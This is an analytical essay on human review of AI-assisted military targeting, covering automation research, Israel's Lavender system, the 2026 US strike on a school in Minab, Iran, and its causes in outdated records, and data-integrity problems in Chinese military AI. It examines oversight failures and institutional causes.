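Reviewers with plenty of time can still miss errors if errors are rare. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols overlooked submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps, and asked them to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour.

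The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used this research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), her classic paper on factories and power stations. She argued that automation can expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure the machine is doing it properly. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms would have to take over the monitoring, though someone then has to notice when the alarms fail.

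Her other ironies are about skill. Operators learn how a process works by running it and seeing the results, and they lose that knowledge when they only supervise. Yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. An analyst who has spent two years confirming yellow boxes has had little practice at finding a launcher in an unmarked image. Bainbridge was writing about industrial control, but she also described the cognitive gap in its simplest form. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

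*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable in the three decades after Bainbridge's paper, but the ironies remained. Greater reliability may make them worse. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of what is going on and less able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Psychologists call this state of mind being "out of the loop". An officer can be out of the loop in this sense even if the law requires their approval for every strike.

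In an earlier experiment by Endsley, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those with a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide on their own. How much control people had kept while the system was working made a large difference. This suggests that reviewers should do part of the analysis themselves instead of only approving the result, although this uses up some of the time the software saved.

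Aviation offers an example of what happens when a crew stops monitoring. A lecture published by NASA cites a China Airlines jumbo jet that lost thrust in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust while the crew concentrated on the engine. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered it.

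Research on searching for rare objects applies more directly to targeting reviewers than the vigilance studies do, because reviewers are busier than a pilot on a long flight or a person watching a clock. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images in a simulated baggage screening task. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. They were busy throughout, but had grown used to answering "no". A reviewer who almost always finds that the software was right may likewise grow used to answering "yes".

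Soldiers can stay alert to a system's weaknesses in the right conditions. Probasco reports that during the 18th Airborne Corps' work on Maven, some soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. But they were taking part in regular exercises meant to expose faults, with the engineers close at hand, and soldiers working through a queue of targets on a night shift have neither advantage.

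### Two accounts of Lavender

Israel's Lavender system scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address and phone number could raise a person's score.

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), the first account of the program of that name, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a recommendation. One said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was a man. Lavender was known to be wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, as many as 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

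The Israeli military rejected this description. In its reply, which Elliott quotes, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that the military also said analysts had to examine each target independently. The same article cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

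The second account comes from a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, republished by the NZ Herald. At the start of the war, about 300 soldiers staffed Israel's target centre around the clock, and vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel, a related system, took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. Commanders cut the requirement to one, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

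The *Post* shows that some reviews lasted much longer than 20 seconds, but it does not refute the officers who described short ones. One of its sources said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male, which is almost exactly what Abraham reported. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week.

Arithmetic nevertheless supports the emphasis on commanders. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target handled "dozens of them every day", according to testimony in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets*. Even 90 targets would take only half an hour at that speed. The officer may have had other duties, but the number of targets alone cannot explain such short reviews. Spending two hours on each of the 37,000 people on the list would take 74,000 hours. If half of the 300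 soldiers were on duty at any time, around the clock, and did nothing else, they would finish in about three weeks. This would have slowed the campaign considerably, but it was possible.

Commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to accept. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the *Post* that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. The human rights group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, said the limit in the Gaza war was about 15 civilians for a low-level militant. Commanders could apply a permissive limit to so many targets only because software supplied the names and places. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that Gospel produced 100 a day.

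### Where the saved time goes

If a force reviews every target at length, a launcher may fire before the review is finished. Speed can also protect people. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, reports in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A warning is useless if it arrives after the missile. A false warning usually leads to no more than a detour, but a strike on a false target can kill a family, so the benefits of fast warnings are a weak argument for fast strikes. Brennan also wants analysts who know when to question the machine.

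Supporters also argue that faster software leaves more time for thought. If staffs really spent 97 percent of their time gathering data, as Cukor said, software that halved that time would let them spend about 17 times as long on analysis. CSIS therefore maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous.

That depends on headquarters keeping the people and using their time for checking, but most of the available evidence suggests headquarters have used that time for other things. The 18th Airborne Corps presented its gains as a smaller staff, and its leaders next wanted to make more decisions per hour. In Gaza, the officer who described having "zero added-value as a human" also said the process saved a lot of time. Another soldier told the *Post* about software that estimated how many people were still in a district by counting mobile phones. It missed children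 without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. The soldier said telephoning residents would have been slower but more accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

The evidence from Iran is thinner. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence on a target, and that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia of RUSI said the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than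 humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These are informed opinions, but none includes how many minutes anyone spent on a target. A log of review times would settle the question, and Central Command could presumably produce one.

Time saved by computers may also disappear because they produce more to review. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld's observation that armed forces bought computers to cope with a flood of information, and that the computers then produced much more of it. Target lists can grow in the same way. When Israel's prepared list ran low, its military used Gospel to refill it and kept up the pace of bombing. By July 2026 the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A short list gives staff a chance to check targets more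 carefully, but it can also tempt them to accept weaker ones.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Checks are much easier to fit in after a strike, when there is no longer a risk that the target will move. At two hours each, reviewing all 13,000 strikes would take 26,000 hours, or about 163 working days for twenty people working eight hours a day. The next staff to rely on the software would then know how often it had been wrong.

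## How records, routines and reporting shape what the machine knows

A reviewer checking a target will spend much of the time reading records that other people made. If a database lists a school as a barracks, a careful reviewer and a hurried one may approve the same strike. Software has the same weakness because it usually has only the records and cannot inspect the building. The quality of the records depends on who is responsible for updating them, whether corrections reach the people choosing targets, and whether people can safely report bad news.

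### Lindsay's argument about institutions

Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI has succeeded in business because institutions had already made the relevant parts of the world orderly. By institutions he means the rules that help people solve shared problems, and the technical standards and agreements that support those rules. A ride-sharing company can automate route-finding and billing because maps come in standard formats and it has records of many earlier trips, but it still relies on the driver to get through a crowded street.

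War has much less of this order. Enemies lie and break agreements, and no court can stop them. Officials on the same side also disagree about what the war is for and which targets are acceptable. Lindsay checks war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for identifying tasks suited to machine learning.

| A task suits machine learning if | Lindsay's view of war |
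|---|---|
| It has well-defined inputs and outputs | Hundreds of factors interact |
| Large sets of digital examples exist | Every war has unique features, and exercises supply data for only some tactical tasks |
| Goals and feedback are clear | Goals are disputed and change, so forces measure their own activity instead |
| It needs no long reasoning from background knowledge | Most command decisions need it |
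| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders expect staff to justify their advice |
| Some error is tolerable | Often true, but less so for nuclear operations or hostage rescues |
| The thing to be learned changes slowly | Both sides keep changing their methods |
| It needs no dexterity or mobility | Fighting is physical, and equipment needs constant repair |

The fourth condition is out of date, since current models can reason at length from background knowledge, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 showed. The conditions about examples, feedback and change are less dated because they describe the world the machine works in. A more capable model can infer more from poor data, but it can't recover a fact that is missing from every record it can access.

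Lindsay draws on an older dispute about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the project, argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, and that the enemy could change its missiles or decoys on the day of the attack. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

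Lindsay argues that military AI works where a problem is stable and an organisation has built the standards and routines to support it, as in much of logistics and administration. Armed forces that want more AI will therefore need more of these routines, and he warns that the resulting bureaucracy could become unmanageable.

### The school at Minab

By these standards, a school building should be an easy problem. It stays in one place and satellites can photograph it repeatedly. The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, had murals along its yard and had been online for years. (It taught boys as well as girls, though many reports call it a girls' school.)

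The building was originally part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* uses satellite images to date its conversion. A wall separated it from the base by 2015, it had its own entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible by 2017.

The American target records were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this site. If neither office was sure which of them was responsible, each could have left the job to the other.

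News reports also disagree about the building's classification in the entry. One of the *Post*'s sources said it was listed as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, it was listed as a naval facility.

The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Entries were already out of date in the mid-2010s, when some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old.

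In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the correction never reached the commanders who later relied on the database. A US official gave AP a similar account, saying that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, but that the staffs and agencies involved did not share the finding widely enough and target developers did not know about it.

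Reviewers examined the site several more times without correcting the entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Later approvals add little to the first if every reviewer starts from the same entry and the same old pictures.

According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old. Pictures from 2019 should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area, so their age may have mattered less than what reviewers were looking for. A reviewer who is asked to confirm that a known military building is still standing can say yes without considering who uses it.

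Experienced people were also scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Hegseth later cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that worked to reduce civilian harm. Wes Bryant, who had worked there, told AP that the cuts ended its work on updating the no-strike lists, which staff knew were out of date. Senator Mark Kelly said in a Senate hearing that he understood Central Command's own civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*.

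### Warnings, strike and investigation

Central Command was adding targets quickly before the war, including hundreds of new locations in the final weeks. The platform its staff used to develop targets contained alerts that intelligence was out of date and needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which recounts a CNN investigation. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites CNN's sources as saying that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

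A warning that a target's record is old is easy to dismiss if most targets on the list have one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 targets have old records and that five of those 600 sites have become civilian. Fewer than one warning in a hundred would then point to a civilian site, and checking each site for two hours would take 1,200 hours. But the United States helped to choose when this war began, and fixed buildings would still have been there a week later, so commanders could have delayed the strikes on sites they had not rechecked.

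Two more checks might have caught the mistake. Commanders can order target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command ordered it. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would also normally have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could ask for computer vision, the tool best suited to finding changes, to compare older and newer satellite images, but only after they had noticed something odd themselves.

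On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, teachers at an Iranian school were calling parents to collect their children when missiles hit. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). AP reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Airwars puts the full toll at between 157 and 168.

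After a strike, the American military assesses the damage in stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. Cohen's sources said that within a week these stages indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered that stage. A US official told CNN that an independent inquiry had replaced it and that both could not happen at once, but one of the other sources said they could.

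A general from outside Central Command led that inquiry and submitted a report in April. Central Command kept the report for further work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, the official said. Meanwhile, only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although other commanders were still attacking targets in Iran.

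An independent inquiry is a good way to decide who was at fault, but a weaker reason to restrict information about how the mistake happened, because staffs choosing the next day's targets might be relying on equally old entries. After an American strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

The secrecy angered senators. In a letter that the U.S. Senate (2026) published on 13 July, they demanded that Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, provide the complete report and a plan to prevent a repeat. They wrote that, if the reported toll was right, this was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. In a letter eleven days later, Kaine asked what formal procedures let an analyst raise a concern about a target, and what review has to follow. These questions may be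 more useful than asking which AI model the staff used, because they would also apply to a paper target list.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a September report by Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

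These checks should be better than an age warning because they look for signs that an entry is wrong. In the invented example, a comparison with maps and business listings might flag 40 of the 1,000 targets, including four of the five civilian sites. One flag in ten would be right, and checking them all would take 80 hours. A commander would find these flags much harder to dismiss as a formality. The comparison would still miss the fifth site, perhaps because it was a small clinic that no map showed.

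Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst agrees, someone has to change the database entry separately. Until then, another planner could take the same target from the database without going through Maven. This is still an improvement on 2019, when the correction was in a tool that target developers did not see.

### What officials have confirmed

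Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from people who would not give their names. The investigation remained unpublished when Bloomberg described the changes to Maven in September. The main claims have very different support:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The school strike "correlated" with a US strike | Cooper, in testimony to Congress |
| Humans make the final decisions on what to shoot | Cooper, in public |
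| The target information was outdated | Anonymous officials and other sources, in several news reports |
| An analyst identified the school in about 2019 | Anonymous sources, including AP's US official |
| Senior commanders bypassed warnings | Three anonymous sources, to CNN |
| Overreliance on AI contributed | Officials involved in the unreleased review, to Bloomberg |

Cooper made the admission after he and his staff looked into 39 incidents that the *New York Times* reported, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. He said only the one in Minab matched an American strike. President Trump said around the end of June that he did not think the United States was responsible, and in July he said that old intelligence or a mistake might have been involved.

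Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Cooper also told Congress the school was on "an active IRGC cruise missile base", which made the investigation unusually complex. AP's analysis partly supports him. The school and the base were inside one outer wall, but a fence had separated them for about a decade. Experts told the *Post* that being next to a base, or even within its grounds, did not make the school a legitimate target.

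Several news organisations independently found sources who blamed outdated information, so that part of the account is fairly well supported. It is less clear who was to blame for individual failures, because intelligence officials have an interest in saying that commanders ignored their warnings, and commanders in saying that the intelligence was bad. Only the full report, with its interviews and records, could show how much ignored warnings and bad intelligence each contributed.

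### Did AI help cause the strike?

One reading is that AI carried an old mistake into a much faster campaign. According to the *Post*, Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied precise coordinates. Three people familiar with vetting told the newspaper that the speed and scale of the operation may have kept older targets from being rechecked. Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. Some headlines went further than the findings. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, for example, presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike.

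The other reading is that people made the mistake and that AI with better links to other data would probably have caught it. Albergotti's sources said that the compound would have been on a list of fixed targets the United States had built up over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. A simple internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts therefore want software to compare every target with services such as Google Maps and pass any discrepancies to a person. A Lawfare commentary also rejects the focus on AI and blames the Defense Department's practices.

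The two readings can both be true because they concern different systems. The first is about Maven as Central Command used it in February, and the second is about a system with connections and routine checks that Central Command apparently lacked. It's quite possible that the first system contributed to the deaths and that the second would have prevented them.

The mistake predated the software. The building had been separate from the base for about two years when the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, and planners with paper maps might also have put a Revolutionary Guard naval base on their first day's target list. AI more plausibly contributed through speed. If Maven made it possible to strike 1,000 targets in a day and the staff for checking them did not grow to match, an entry like this one was less likely to be checked carefully. Former officials gave O'Connor a similar explanation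 of the wider war, saying that the AI systems largely worked as programmed but the people may have been unable to keep up.

The hope that AI will catch such mistakes also needs evidence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. That is weak evidence about today's proposals, because Project Maven began by analysing drone video, whereas the new checks compare records. A fairer test would give the updated Maven old target files, some containing schools and clinics identified since, and count how many of those sites it flags.

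### False reports and Chinese military AI

Records can also be wrong because people are afraid to report the truth, though nobody appears to have lied about the building in Minab. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that such records threaten China's military AI. By January 2026, five of the six members Xi Jinping appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, were gone or under investigation. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has a strong reason to report that everything is going well.

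Suppose two brigades each have 100 armoured vehicles, of which 70 work. One commander reports 70 and the other reports 95. Planning software that compares the reports will give the harder mission to the second brigade, which is no stronger than the first. The comparison may also make the honest commander look incompetent, so next year both may report 95. Lim expects this problem in systems that use readiness reports, logistics data and personnel records. Systems that rely on cameras or underwater sensors are less exposed to it.

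To see whether the Chinese military discusses the danger, Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in *PLA Daily*, its official newspaper, from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or party control. The newspaper ran 45 articles in 2018 stating that a human commander must make the final decision when forces use AI, and 153 in 2025. The usual reason given was that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

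The number of articles asserting the commander's authority rose 3.4-fold, but the number linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the assertion became only slightly more common among articles on the subject. The newspaper has kept repeating the principle as its interest in AI has grown, but the counts do not show that it has become much more worried.

Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles linking AI to training data or data quality, including nine in 2018 and 77 in 2025. The term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Well over a hundred articles discussed AI and data integrity together, but none connected false reports written under political pressure with the data that military AI would use. The closest matches were about civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation or technical flaws.

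The keyword searches counted how often certain phrases occurred, and nobody classified each article by hand, so the searches could have missed an indirect or unusually worded discussion. Lim tried several sets of terms, which makes it less likely that he missed a common argument, but he could still have missed a rare one. The newspaper prints only what the military authorities permit. The absence of such discussion could mean that officers have not seen the problem, or that they have seen it and cannot publish it, and Lim acknowledges that open sources cannot show which is true.

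He also argues that a military cannot address a problem it cannot discuss in its own press, which seems too strong. Inspectors could check a brigade's report against the vehicles in its garage even if no newspaper wrote about Xi's purges. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so it knows that false reporting happens. The harder problem is that the inspectors report to the same leadership and may have the same fears.

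Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) conclude in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study, that the Chinese military sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. They drew on more than 9,000 unclassified requests for AI-related products and services that the military published in 2023 and 2024. One request was for software to predict how certain kinds of events would develop, and another was for control of more than 80 airborne assets at once.

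These requests show what parts of the military wanted to buy, which may differ from what they received or use. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The study leaves out classified purchases and does not count how many requests fell into each category. Many of the systems would also draw on news, social media or sensors, so false readiness reports would affect only some of them.

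Lim sees a conflict between the purchases and *PLA Daily*'s insistence on human command. The conflict may be smaller than he thinks, because an inexperienced general can make the final decision while software supplies most of the reasoning behind it. That would satisfy the newspaper's principle, but the general would find it hard to notice when the software had relied on an exaggerated report.

Political pressure can affect American assessments too, though the CNN account describes nothing on the scale of China's purges. In 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The assessment outraged Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders omitted the DIA's full review of the Minab strike to avoid a repeat. The US official's explanation, that the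 independent inquiry replaced the review, is also possible. If the source is right, senior leaders feared an unwelcome answer and so skipped a routine that might have exposed other outdated targets.

### Integrators and what gets lost between groups

The people who build a military AI system rarely work beside the people who use it. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes a third group, which it calls integrators, who fit the system into an organisation's existing equipment, procedures and habits. They tell developers what users need and teach users what the output means. When something goes wrong, investigators tend to blame the design or the user and may overlook the integrators' work.

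Müller and colleagues describe this work as a series of steps. Integrators first join developers and users in deciding what the system should do and whether AI suits the task. They then help find relevant data and test the model before combining it with other sources of intelligence and training its users. After that, somebody has to maintain it and plan for shutting it down in an emergency. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but a target database needs the same work.

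A small choice in screen design can hide information that a planner needs. For example, a database might store the date when someone last checked each entry, but the developers of a map program might leave the date off its icons to avoid clutter, assuming that users will click for details. A planner who sees a sharp icon in the right place may then assume that the entry is current. The planner would know why the date matters, but may never have discussed it with the developers. An integrator who has watched planners at work could ask for old entries to appear in a different colour.

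The paper's historical examples show that good components are not enough. Aeroplanes first flew in 1903, but no pilot landed one on a moving ship until 1917, and practical aircraft carriers needed further inventions, such as cables to stop landing aircraft. In 1942, American codebreakers suspected that the Japanese codeword "AF" meant Midway. They had Midway broadcast a false message about a water shortage, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Better training might have led the Japanese to vary their codewords.

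Müller and colleagues think AI advice on going to war is harder to integrate than cryptography, because people can tell a code is broken when the enemy acts on a secret message, whereas nobody can know what would have happened without a war. They are right about war but seem too optimistic about codes, because an organisation can suffer a clear failure without tracing it to the right cause. In 1943, after their defeat at Midway, the Japanese still transmitted Admiral Yamamoto's travel plans in a code the Americans could read, and American pilots shot down his aircraft.

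Target records fall between these cases. Whether a building is a school has a definite answer, and someone can often find it before a strike, so the integrator's task at Minab looks more manageable than judging advice about starting a war. The intelligence tool stored the analyst's note and the target database supplied its official entry, so both may have worked as their developers intended. But the two were not connected, and no one was responsible for noticing that.

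Armed forces have done this kind of work before. Parnas recalled that programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and that soldiers' trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on the walls. The joint changes to Maven are also integration work, though they came after the deaths at Minab. A simple test before the war would have been to enter a correction in the analyst's tool and check whether it appeared in the target database. Repairing the link would have taken longer, because the agencies would have had to agree on who could change the official entry and how quickly.

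## How rank, shared habits and responsibility affect judgement

A correction or doubt can fail to reach the right person even when every database works, because people also have to pass it on. Staff at each level of a headquarters summarise for a busier superior, and they often cut caveats first.

Suppose an analyst writes that the software labelled a vehicle a launcher with a score of 84 percent, that it could also be a crane, and that another drone pass would settle it. Her section head has forty such notes and puts "probable launcher" in the evening summary. The operations officer then briefs "a launcher at the crossroads". Nobody has lied, but the commander doesn't know that the analyst suggested another drone pass.

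Doubt also disappears when a conclusion depends on several judgments and each office reports only its own. Imagine that one analyst is 80 percent sure the vehicle is a launcher. A second is 80 percent sure that, if so, it belongs to a certain brigade. A third is 80 percent sure that, if both are true, the brigade is preparing to fire. The commander hears only the last figure, but the chance that the whole story is true is

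$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$$

Software makes this easier to overlook once the first score has become an icon on a map.

Probabilities expressed in words can mislead as easily as those expressed in numbers. In 1951 American intelligence officials warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that wrote the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

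Rank, shared habits and responsibility can also affect judgement when no AI is involved. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied on a defector code-named Curveball for its claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, a Defense Department employee who had met Curveball emailed his doubts to a CIA official shortly before Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations. The official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. Curveball later admitted that he had made up the laboratories.

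That employee at least had reasons a superior could follow. An analyst who disputes a machine's label may have only an impression that the picture looks wrong, and can't identify the step where the software made a mistake. In a briefing, that impression is a weak argument against a figure of 84 percent, even if little evidence supports the figure.

### Why juniors keep quiet

In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents in which crew errors played a part. The captain had been flying in more than 80 percent of them, although captains and first officers usually take turns. In 31 of the 37, someone had failed to monitor or challenge a mistake. The captain was probably flying in so many of the accidents because first officers find it harder to correct a captain than the other way round, though some of the difference may be because captains take over in bad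 conditions.

If a commander has championed a piece of software, contradicting its output can feel like contradicting the commander. An officer who rejects a correct recommendation and lets a launcher escape has also acted on his own authority, so he risks more blame than one who accepts a wrong recommendation and can say he followed the approved procedure. These are plausible guesses about headquarters, not findings. The West Point cadets had no superior to please when they judged the machine's advice, so that experiment could not show how rank affects people's willingness to disagree.

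Even moderate reluctance to speak up can have a large effect. If five people see a wrong recommendation before it reaches the commander, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing the error, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of them notices. If only one in four of those who notice speaks up, the chance that the commander hears an objection falls to 32 percent. A commander who treats silence as five independent approvals will be far too confident in the recommendation.

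Speaking up achieves little if senior staff have decided to live with the problem. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said in a Sky documentary that analysts routinely warned their seniors that nobody had reviewed some of the target records for Iran for years. Internal rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but by his account the leadership considered the lapse acceptable. One former employee's account is weak evidence about a whole agency, but if he is right, the warnings reached leaders who had grown used to the problem.

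### Unit culture and adoption

An army's habits also affect whether it adopts a new system and what it uses the system for. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, studied this in the Australian Army, whose research centre funded the work. They interviewed 17 serving officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. They chose officers from both higher headquarters and field units because earlier observers had noticed cultural differences between the two.

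Neads and colleagues use "military culture" to mean the beliefs and accepted ways of working that doctrine, training and barracks life reinforce. Culture influences what officers think a new machine is good for. In 1940 French tanks were in many respects better than German ones, but French officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out an offensive, so they kept to a defensive strategy. Culture can also make a technology more attractive. Between the world wars, the new Irish army embraced British-style mechanisation, which it could hardly afford, because it suited its image of itself as a professional force.

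Culture also affects how hard it is to change. New machines usually need new doctrine and organisation, which threaten somebody's speciality, and units have to work through the early faults. Officers who dislike the idea behind a system are less likely to put in that effort.

Neads and colleagues cite studies of the US military that found junior officers were often too busy learning their trade to care much about innovation, while reform-minded senior commanders had been pivotal to some recent changes. This is a problem for decision-support systems because the senior officer whose backing gets a system adopted may be the person junior officers least want to contradict about it.

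The officers mostly accepted the official view that China was destabilising the region, and several worried about the range, precision and speed of modern weapons. These concerns gave them a reason to want automation, whatever they thought of particular machines. Eighteen interviews can show the range of opinion in an army, but not how common each opinion is. The interviews also predate ChatGPT and deal largely with expectations, which may change once people have used a system for a year.

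### Skill and variety of thought

Daily use of a system may change the people who use it. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that language models make their users write and reason more alike. The paper reviews existing research rather than reporting an experiment. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes a 2026 version and attributes it to the Air Force Research Laboratory, but the August 2025 version cited here lists only University of Southern California affiliations.

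The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. A model tends to produce likely continuations, so its output drifts towards the most common ways of writing in its training data. Training on human ratings can narrow the range further. Millions of people then read and reuse the output, and their writing shifts in the same direction. Sourati and colleagues extend the argument to reasoning. They think asking models to reason step by step rewards explicit, linear inference and may discourage intuitive or associative thinking. Dehghani told Washington Technology that experienced analysts might stop using the "gut feeling" strategies that help them spot rare exceptions.

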